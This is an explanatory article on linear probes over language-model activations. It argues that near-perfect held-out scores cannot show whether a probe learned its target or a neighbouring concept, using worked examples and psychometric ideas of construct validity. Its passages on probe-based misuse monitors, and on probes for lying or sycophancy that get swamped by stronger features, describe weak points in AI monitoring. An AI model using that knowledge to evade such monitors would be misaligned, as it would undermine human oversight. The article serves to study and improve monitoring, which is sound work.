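# Linear probes that fire on a neighbouring concept, and the test sets that reveal it

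## What a linear probe is and how it is usually tested

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to detect whether a concept is present in the network's input. The concept might be a part of speech, the truth of a statement, or a request for help with a cyberattack. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under this name for image-recognition networks, and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea back to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

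A probe can classify nearly every test example correctly and still have learned a related concept instead of the intended one. For example, a probe meant to detect "invasive species" might detect the broader subject of "ecology".

### From a text to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list, taking into account the tokens before it. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Because the list has a fixed length, it is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 entries.

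A passage of 200 tokens produces 200 vectors at every layer, but the probe needs one, so researchers usually keep the last token's vector or average over all the tokens. The last token is a reasonable choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, it is the only position that can carry information about the whole passage. Averaging still works surprisingly well. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy, on short generated texts. For ambition, the average beat the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B, and it reached 87% accuracy even on the raw token vectors, before any layer had put the words into context. In stories of 32 sentences, where ambition appeared in only two, the running average diluted the signal and the last token did better.

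The 87% came from an average of raw token vectors, which reflects little more than which words occur in a text. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for most of the probe's accuracy, and related subjects share much of their vocabulary.

### The score, the direction and the threshold

Write *h* for the activation. A linear probe computes a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With an invented activation (2, −1, 3), weights (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −2, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. A real probe does the same with a few thousand entries.

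The weight vector *w* is called the probe direction because w·h grows as the activation *h* moves along *w* and doesn't change as *h* moves at right angles to *w*. The probe's output therefore depends only on the activation's position along this direction, whatever else the activation encodes about the text.

There are two common ways to find *w*. The simpler one is the difference of class means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation over the positives (examples that contain the concept) and μ⁻ is the average over the negatives (examples that do not). The other is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio used the multi-class version and pointed out that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that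 is only locally the best.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, will tilt away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature, because that separates the training data more cleanly.

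Tilting often improves the test score, though. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the methods using 400 training examples and activations of 2,048 to 2,560 entries. Logistic regression scored perfectly on held-out data in 67% of cases, and the difference of means did so in 17%. On some concepts, including causation and authorization, the difference of means missed information that logistic regression easily recovered. But in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, the gap was small in every style of writing but one, where the difference of means did better on all four models. So neither method is better in general. More importantly here, both use only two labelled sets of vectors, and the name of the concept plays no part in the calculation.

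To turn a probe's score into a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold. The probe "fires" on an input when the score is above the threshold. With logistic regression, the obvious threshold is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, and Abdelwahab and colleagues used this. People who run probes on live traffic tend to choose more carefully. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set the threshold on a separate batch of data to minimise a weighted sum of errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless requests. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but makes the probe miss more positives.

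### The standard test

To test a probe, researchers usually collect labelled examples, shuffle them, train on one part and measure performance on the rest. This is a same-distribution test, because the test examples, though not used in training, come from the same place as the training examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the test. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of ways to combine token vectors, used 700 positives and 700 negatives for training and 300 of each for testing.

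The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious to the reader of the scans than a randomly chosen healthy one.

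One can compute the AUROC by pairing every positive with every negative and taking the fraction of pairs in which the positive scores higher, counting a tie as half. If three positives score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three negatives score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Hanley and McNeil did the same with one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of the 2,958 pairs, counting ties as halves, for an AUROC of 0.893.

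The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how well a probe works at a particular threshold. In the small example, a probe with its threshold at 0 fires on all three positives and one of the three negatives, a false-positive rate of one third. Adding 10 to all six scores makes the probe fire on everything but leaves the AUROC at 8/9.

The same-distribution test can detect when a probe has fit its training examples by accident, which can happen when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and retrained their probes, and accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50%. This shows that their original probes depended on a real relation between activations and labels, but not which relation. They warn that the test score may overstate how well the probes would perform on new text, because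 one language model generated all their examples from one prompt.

### A constructed example: the invasive-species probe

In a hypothetical example, someone wants a probe for invasive species. They gather positive passages on zebra mussels in the Great Lakes, cane toads in Australia and kudzu in the American South, and negative passages on sport, finance and cooking. They run the passages through a language model, average the activations for each passage at a middle layer, and fit a logistic regression on most of the data. The AUROC on the held-out data is close to 1.

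Then a passage on food webs arrives, about owls that eat voles that eat grass, with no invader in it. Does the probe fire?

The procedure so far does not show whether the probe will fire on a passage about food webs. The collection contained no such passage, so the builders never labelled one and the shuffle could not put one into the test set. Given one, the probe will return a score, as it does for any vector, but the score could fall on either side of the threshold.

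*Invasive species* is the target concept, the one the probe is meant to detect. *Ecology* is its superclass, a broader concept that contains it. *Food webs* and *pollination* are siblings, other concepts under the same superclass. The superclass and siblings are all neighbours of the target. A neighbour is any concept that is distinct from the target but either related to it or correlated with it in the data, so it need not resemble the target in meaning. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, for example, Klein (2026) studies a probe that separates biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. The neighbour, which Klein calls a "nuisance", is the subject's gender.

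The passage on food webs is also an out-of-distribution example, because the training data did not cover its topic. A passage on medieval music would be out-of-distribution too, but much less useful as a test, because neither a probe that had learned "ecology" nor one that had learned "invasive species" should fire on it. Only the ecology probe should fire on the food web passage. An adversarial held-out set consists of examples like this one, chosen so that a probe relying on a neighbouring concept gives the wrong answer. These examples can be ordinary texts, whereas in much of machine learning "adversarial" refers to tiny computed changes to an image's pixels that make a classifier fail.

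Choosing negatives from sport, finance and cooking is close to published practice. For ten of the seventeen concepts in PoolBench, Agarwal drew the negatives independently, from sources in separate domains. For the other seven, which include hedging and causation, Agarwal used the positive passages themselves, rewritten to remove the marks of the concept. Every method scored above 0.90 on six concepts, all with independently drawn negatives. Scores stayed near chance on five of the seven concepts with rewritten negatives. Part of that gap must come from the concepts, since hedging is subtler than bureaucratic prose, and Agarwal spread each concept over at least three source domains as a precaution. But the pattern is what one would expect if easy negatives lead to high scores.

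### Two claims that rest on one number

An AUROC reported for the invasive-species probe may be meant to support either of two claims. The first is that the two sets of passages can be told apart from the activations, which Klein calls decodability. The AUROC supports this claim directly. The second is that the probe's score measures invasive species, so that it rises when invasive species enter a text and stays the same when only something else changes. Klein argues that this claim needs separate evidence. In particular, the score should not depend on a neighbouring concept once the target is held fixed, and a same-distribution test does not check for that.

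(Some authors make a third claim, that the network itself uses the information the probe has found. Belinkov explains at length why probe accuracy cannot establish it. It is a separate matter, because a probe could measure its target perfectly while the network ignored the information altogether.)

How much the difference matters depends on what the probe is used for. Alain and Bengio wanted to know whether parts of a network hold information about some factor, and how this changes with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error in choosing among a thousand labels fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they tested. Such a study only needs to show that the information can be decoded, but a researcher who calls *w* the network's direction for invasive species needs to show more than that.

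In the past few years probes have moved "from an analysis tool to a deployment tool", as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) puts it, because they are cheap to run. A model already computes its activations to answer, so a monitor that reads them adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double it. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers used for comparison, and Google used their findings in the misuse monitors it now runs on Gemini.

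Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions, which are far more common. A probe that had learned the concept "computer security" could score very well on a test whose negatives were about cooking, but in deployment it would also fire on defenders' requests.

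## Why a near-perfect test score does not show which concept was learned

The builders did not train the invasive-species probe on the test passages, but those passages pair subject with label exactly as the training passages do. In the constructed collection, every positive passage is about ecology and every negative passage is about something else. If the builders shuffle the passages and hold back 30% for the test, this is true of both parts. The rules "fire on invasive species" and "fire on ecology" therefore give the same result on every passage, so no score computed from the test passages can show which rule the probe learned.

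A random split is meant to make the test set a fair sample of the collection, so that the test score estimates how well the probe would do on more passages of the same kind. A fair sample therefore also reproduces the collection's correlation between the target concept and its neighbour.

Most real collections are less clean. Suppose that 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are about ecology. A probe that detected only ecology would have about 90% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.90 on both the training and test sets. The builders might well notice this and look for a better probe. A probe that responds to a mixture of ecology and invasive species is harder to catch because it need not lose any accuracy.

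### Many directions fit the same labels

The split matters more because many probe directions can fit the same labels. Suppose the training and test sets together contain 1,000 passages, and each activation *h* has 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3-8B. A direction *w* for which w·h is +1 for every positive and −1 for every negative must satisfy 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a solution exists whatever the labels are, and 3,096 degrees of freedom remain. Activations of different passages should normally meet this condition, though some of the solutions would depend on tiny differences between vectors.

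The labels need not mean anything. If someone numbered the passages at random and called the odd ones positive, some direction would separate odd from even perfectly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. The number of ways to label them that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

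C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

When N is no larger than d, the sum in brackets comes to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so the count is 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. For four points in three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. At N = 2d, exactly half of the labellings are separable, and Cover suggested 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. For activations with 4,096 entries, that capacity is 8,192 examples.

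A direction that fits random labels will fail on held-out data, but many different directions can still pass the test. The 1,000 equations above already include the test passages, and the system would remain solvable with another equation setting the food web passage's score to either +1 or −1. Cover calls a new point ambiguous when two boundaries that both separate the examples correctly put it on opposite sides. By his formula, every new point in general position is ambiguous when the examples do not outnumber the dimensions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability research, calls this "underspecification", meaning that many models fit the data equally well but their predictions can differ arbitrarily on new data.

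Cover acknowledged that his result assumes random labels and leaves out both the tendency of real examples to cluster by category and the tendency of training algorithms to put the boundary in the middle of the gap. These limits matter because nobody picks a probe at random from all the directions that separate the data. Logistic regression and the difference of means each return a particular direction. A direction that fires on food webs can therefore fit the labels perfectly without being the one that training finds. Which direction training returns depends on the method and on how the network represents the two concepts, and a score on test data from the same distribution as the training data measures neither.

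### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein gives a simple example of a mixture that loses no accuracy. Let T be 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for the neighbour. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

For the invasive-species probe, let N stand for whether a passage discusses how organisms interact, which can vary separately from the target. For example, an invoice for scraping zebra mussels out of a power station's pipes involves an invasive species but doesn't discuss how organisms interact. With α = 0.8, the four combinations score as follows.

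| Constructed passage | T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cane toads poisoning native predators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Invoice for removing zebra mussels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Owls that eat voles that eat grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Football report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under s₂, the lowest-scoring positive (the invoice passage) gets 1 and the highest-scoring negative (the owl passage) gets 0.8. Every positive therefore scores above every negative, and the AUROC is 1, the same as for s₁. This holds for any α below 1 and any mix of the four kinds of passage, even a test set full of food webs. But replacing the football report with the owl passage leaves s₁ at 0 and raises s₂ by 0.8.

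Real scores are noisy, and with noise the worse measure can do better on the usual test. Suppose T and N always coincide in the data, and both scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average positive then scores 1 point above the average negative under s₁, and 1.8 points above it under s₂. The AUROCs are about 0.76 for s₁ and 0.90 for s₂, so a builder who kept the probe with the higher test score would keep s₂. If the positives were all invoices and the negatives all food webs, the gap under s₂ would shrink to 0.2 and its AUROC to about 0.56, while the AUROC for s₁ would stay at 0.76.

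The example is artificial, but Klein also found real probes with practically equal AUROCs whose sensitivity to a neighbour differed several-fold.

### Construct validity

Psychologists in the 1950s also worked on how to establish what a score measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation and the conditions of the study are all that needs reporting. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. The test might measure academic aspiration, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give different results. Cronbach and Meehl would think it fairly safe to reject the aspiration explanation if the scores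 had almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values.

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that people supposedly have and that their test performance reflects. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the test score as a measure of the construct. For a probe, the construct is the target concept, and the AUROC corresponds to the correlation with sweating.

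Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent measures of the same trait, from discriminant evidence, which is the lack of close agreement with measures of different traits. Their classic example of a failure is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while the humour part correlated at 0.48 with a reading comprehension test from an ordinary mental-alertness battery. Somebody who checked only for positive correlations among the parts would have missed that the test gave little sign of measuring anything separate from general mental ability.

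A held-out AUROC is convergent evidence, since it measures agreement between the probe's score and the labels. It is a weak form of it, too. Campbell and Fiske distinguish validity, which is agreement between very different methods, from reliability, which is agreement between very similar ones. Training and test passages that come from one shuffled collection are about as similar as two sets of examples can be. Discriminant evidence is missing altogether. It requires examples in which the neighbour changes while the target stays fixed, and the invasive-species collection has none. (Across a whole collection the score may still correlate with the neighbour, because the concepts themselves are correlated.)

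The comparison with psychology is imperfect, because a careful reader can usually decide whether a passage is about an invasive species, but nobody can look up a student's true anxiety. Even so, agreement with correct labels isn't enough to show that the score measures invasive species. The labels cover only the passages in the collection, while the claim also covers passages that nobody has collected yet. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about the counsellor who must forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test.

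"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" notes that a correlation can be too high. An intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", because children of different ages should overlap in ability. The same may be true of probes. When a probe for a subtle concept has an AUROC of 1.00, it is worth checking whether the two sets of texts differ in some more obvious way.

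### What the usual safeguards rule out

Researchers have several useful ways to check that a probe's score is not an artefact, but a probe that detects ecology could pass all of these checks.

Collecting more passages in the same way makes the estimate of the AUROC more precise. By Cover's count, a linear classifier also has almost no chance of fitting arbitrary labels to well over 8,192 examples, so a good fit at that size means that the labels follow some pattern in the activations. That pattern could be ecology rather than the intended concept. A larger collection might include a few passages about food webs among the negatives. Suppose they make up 1% of the negatives, and the probe scores them just like positives but ranks every other negative below the positives. A positive then outscores a food-web passage only half the time, and the AUROC is 0.995. It will be about 0.995 with a thousand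 negatives or a million, because the share of food-web passages stays the same.

Cross-validation divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten probes, holding out a different part for testing each time. This guards against a lucky split but not against a correlation present in all ten parts.

Retraining a probe on shuffled labels, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, rules out chance. If the real score beats all 20 shuffled runs, the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to both invasive species and ecology, so the result is the same whichever concept the original probe learned.

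*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known safeguard against an overly powerful probe. In its part-of-speech tagging task, a probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective, from each word's activation. For the control task, the paper gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

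On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence that it found anything more in the activations, because it is much better at memorising. The linear probe was also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut to the tag.

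Other researchers have questioned whether control tasks measure memorisation properly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags create a task quite unlike natural language, on which the best possible model just memorises words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prompting the model for tags scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

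Even if control tasks worked perfectly, they would not separate ecology from invasive species, because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations and the type of classifier, not on which concept the original probe learned. If both candidate probes score 99% on the real labels and a linear classifier scores 60% on the control, the selectivity is 39 percentage points for both. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which also penalises complicated probes. In the invasive-species collection, the labels for the two concepts are identical, so they need the same number of bits.

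High selectivity indicates that a probe did not reach its score mainly by memorising. The property it picked up could be the target or anything that correlates with the target in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

### Testing against a named alternative

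A control can rule out a neighbouring concept if it preserves that concept's relationship to the labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) read activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether transplanting an activation into another run, called a patch, will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes all other information from the labels. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other. This is evidence that position isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't evidence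 against any other rival explanation.

The same control would expose the weakness of the invasive-species collection. All the ecology passages are positive and all the others are negative, so shuffling the labels within each group changes nothing, and the control probe would match the original exactly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for this kind of test in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and reporting which ones remain. One alternative is that the network's training contributed nothing. The researchers trained linear probes for positive and negative sentiment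 on 1,000 film-review sentences, using activations from BERT, a language model from Google, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model clearly beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Presumably even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can classify many sentences by words like "terrible".

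Comparing the sentiment probes only with guessing would have made them look like a discovery about BERT. Comparison with the random copies avoids that mistake, but it can't show whether a probe learned the intended concept or a neighbouring one. Training probably improves a model's representation of ecology as well as its representation of invasive species, so a probe for either could score higher than probes on the random copies.

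Every concept has countless neighbours, so no finite set of tests can exclude them all. Klein accepts this and describes passing the tests as "necessary evidence, not construct validity". Researchers can still identify the most likely rival concepts, such as ecology for the invasive-species probe, and test whether the probe fires on them.

### What a good score does establish

A high AUROC still shows that the labels are decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's entries ranks new examples *from the same source* in close agreement with their labels.

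The invasive-species probe could be using information about invaders, ecology, Latin species names or the style of nature writing to produce that ranking. The score does not show that the network represents invasive species separately from any of these. Without a baseline such as random weights or raw word vectors, the score also does not show that training the network added anything to the information already in the words.

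A near-perfect test score is enough for some purposes. If a librarian has an archive of passages on invaders, sport, finance and cooking, has labelled a random tenth of it and wants to sort the rest, the held-out score is the right measure, and a probe for ecology would sort the archive as well as a probe for invaders.

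## How a probe learns "ecology" instead of the concept it was trained on

In the constructed collection, ecology fits the labels as well as invasive species does, so fitting the labels does not favour the target. Training gives weight to both concepts depending on how strongly each appears in the activations, so if ecology appears more strongly, the result is mostly an ecology probe.

No published experiment seems to report a probe that learned "ecology" instead of a narrower concept, so the invasive-species probe and the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

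### A worked example

Suppose that the activation for a passage is

h = 6S·u + 2T·v + noise

where S is 1 if the passage is about ecology and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if it is about invasive species and 0 otherwise. The directions *u* and *v* have length 1 and are at right angles. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Ecology thus moves the activation by 6 units, three times as far as invasive species does.

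The positives have an average activation of 6u + 2v, and the negatives on sport, finance and cooking average 0. The difference of means is therefore w = 6u + 2v. An average positive scores 6×6 + 2×2 = 40, and an average negative scores 0. A food web passage has the ecology component, 6u, but not 2v, so it scores 6×6 = 36. The standard deviation of the noise in the score equals the length of w, which is √40, or about 6.32. The threshold is halfway between the two training averages, at 20.

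| Constructed passages | S | T | Average score | Share that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | 1 | 1 | 40 | 99.9% |
| Siblings (food webs, pollination) | 1 | 0 | 36 | 99.4% |
| Sport, finance, cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The AUROC is about 1.000 against the unrelated passages and 0.67 against the siblings. The builders see only the 1.000.

Ecology supplies 36 of the 40 points. Its weight and its activation are each three times as large as the other concept's, and the score multiplies them, so its contribution is nine times as large.

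A probe that used *v* alone would measure the target and ignore ecology. Its AUROC would be 0.92 against both siblings and unrelated passages, which is far better than the trained probe's against siblings but lower against unrelated passages. As with s₁ and s₂ earlier, the worse measure scores higher on the usual test, which uses unrelated passages.

### Why logistic regression finds the same direction

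Logistic regression models the log-odds that a passage is positive (the logarithm of the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't) as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. In this example the true log-odds can be worked out. With equal noise in every direction, they are half the difference between the squared distances from *h* to the two class averages. For equal numbers of positives and negatives, that gives

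½|h − μ⁻|² − ½|h − μ⁺|² = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)·h − ½(|μ⁺|² − |μ⁻|²) = w·h − 20

This is the difference-of-means probe with its threshold at 20, so logistic regression approaches the same direction as the data grow. An average food web passage gets log-odds of 36 − 20 = 16, a probability above 99.9999%. The probe learned to separate passages on invaders from passages on sport, finance or cooking, and its confidence is justified for that choice because a food web passage looks far more like the passages on invaders.

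Once a direction separates the training data perfectly, logistic regression can keep improving its fit by making the weights larger. Researchers usually prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of *w*. The penalty favours whichever feature separates the classes most, where a feature is any property of the text that moves the activation in a consistent way. Widening the gap between the class averages by one point takes a weight of 1/6 on *u* or 1/2 on *v*. The squares of these weights are 1/36 and 1/4, so the penalty is nine times larger when the probe uses only the target, *v*.

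Real noise is uneven, which makes the two methods produce different probes. Suppose that passages vary a great deal in how ecological they are, so that the noise along *u* has a standard deviation of 3. Logistic regression divides each weight by the variance along its direction, which leaves 6/9, or about 0.67, on *u* and 2 on *v*. This tilt, which Marks and Tegmark described, raises the AUROC against siblings to 0.84, but the probe still fires on about half of them. The difference of means stays at 6*u* + 2*v*, so that probe fires on 81% of siblings and its AUROC against them is 0.56.

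### Why the superclass has a direction of its own

The example assumes that a network represents "ecology" separately from what makes this passage about invasive species in particular. Some evidence suggests that networks do something like this for single words. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that the vector for a specific concept, such as "bird", should equal the vector for its broader category, "animal", plus a refinement orthogonal (at right angles) to it. They reason that steering a model from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal it writes about without changing how likely it is to write about an animal.

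Park and colleagues checked this on Gemma, an open model from Google, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into broader and narrower categories. They added Llama 3 in the 2025 conference version. The check subtracts the parent concept's vector from the child's and measures the cosine of the angle between the result and the parent's vector. The cosine is 0 at a right angle. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the check on Gemma 2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* and found cosines near zero, though not exactly zero. Assigning the parents at random moved the cosines well away from zero.

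Researchers disagree about what the right angles mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Nava and Wyart obtained the same pattern from a model of word co-occurrence, without a language model, and conclude that it need not reflect any special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

This result doesn't depend on *u* and *v* being perpendicular. If they are at 60 degrees instead of 90, the average positive scores 52, the average sibling scores 42, and the midpoint threshold moves to 26, so the average sibling is still 16 points above it. In general, if the superclass moves the activation by a distance *a* and the refinement moves it by a distance *b*, the average sibling scores (a² − b²)/2 above the threshold at any angle.

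A bigger difference from the probe is that Park and colleagues studied the unembedding vectors, the fixed list of one vector per token that a model uses to score possible next tokens, while a probe reads activations from the middle of the network. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied those activations. For each subject area and each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the activation for an entity, such as Osaka, and the representation of its parent, Japan. They used the map to derive a direction for each parent, then assigned new entities to the parent whose direction gave the largest dot product. For places, they made the test harder by fitting the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

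On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.93 for organisations, 0.89 for people, 0.72 for organisms, 0.68 for places and 0.52 for research topics. Invasive species and ecology would fit best with research topics, where accuracy was lowest. These figures cover only entities whose parents the model could already identify in a multiple-choice question. Still, editing activations along the directions changed the model's predictions, so the directions were more than a by-product of the fitting. Sakata and colleagues tried edits like subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany". These edits made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject area.

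Some of the method's mistakes resemble the invasive-species probe's, with the broad category right but the specific one wrong. It placed Leping, a Chinese city, correctly in Eastern Asia but wrongly in India, and classified the New York Times Company correctly as a company but wrongly as a consumer goods company. Other mistakes had the specific category right but the broad one wrong, as when it classified a dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. Sakata and colleagues give these examples as illustrations, so they don't show which kind of error is more common.

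### Is the superclass the larger part?

The results in the worked example follow from ecology's strength of 6 and the target's strength of 2. If the strengths were swapped, the probe would fire on only 0.6% of siblings. If they were equal, it would fire on half. The AUROC against unrelated passages would stay at 1.000 in both cases, because it depends only on the two strengths combined.

Nava and Wyart's theory offers a possible reason to expect a strong superclass. They observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that word embeddings built from such co-occurrences vary at least as much along the main directions for broad splits as along those for finer ones (the variation along each direction is its eigenvalue). In their small tree of organisms, the split between plants and animals comes before the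 splits between birds and fish and between flowers and trees. Embeddings from word2vec (an older word-embedding method) and Gemma's unembedding vectors both followed the predicted order much better than shuffled embeddings did.

But an eigenvalue adds up the variation over all the words that a split affects, and a broad split affects more words. The decay curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for that seven-word tree gives an eigenvalue for plants against animals about 1.5 times as large as the one for birds against fish. Yet "flower" and "bird" are only about 1.3 units apart along the plant-animal direction, while "bird" and "fish" are about 1.9 units apart along the bird-fish direction. So for single words, the theory doesn't imply that a superclass dominates.

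A 200-token passage on zebra mussels has words such as "habitat", "predator" and "lake" throughout, and averaging over tokens may well preserve what those words have in common. This is a guess about ecology, and anyone building a probe would have to measure it.

### Which feature wins

In experiments from August 2026, researchers measured this kind of competition for other features. They used 37 properties of text with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and accurate or lying. For each pair of properties, they trained a probe on data in which the two coincided, for example Spanish code against English prose. They then tested it on the combinations it had not seen, Spanish prose and English code. A probe that grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code was classifying by language. The researchers tested all 663 pairs they could build, with the correlation in both directions,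 on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so the probe could not use topic to tell them apart.

The researchers could predict most results from a single number per property, which they called its strength. When they fitted the strengths on every pair but one, the property with the higher strength won the remaining contest 96.5% of the time. The properties ranked in nearly the same order in four other models, including one about 19 times as large.

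For probes, a property's strength was roughly how far it moved the average activation. This is the rule from the worked example, where a sibling fires if *a* is larger than *b*. The researchers point out that simple algebra predicts this result, so the experiment's contribution is evidence that real activations behave enough like the simple model for the algebra to hold.

The strongest properties included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making a weak property more blatant, for instance by rewriting passages so that every sentence was an outrageous falsehood, changed which property the probe favoured in only one of the 663 pairs. Adding an instruction that named the intended property before the passage also had little effect on the probe, though it usually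 helped when the researchers retrained the whole model as a classifier instead.

These results call for caution because a language model wrote most of the passages, an automated system ran many of the experiments, and none of the contests was between a concept and its superclass. According to the write-up, the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct, but at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

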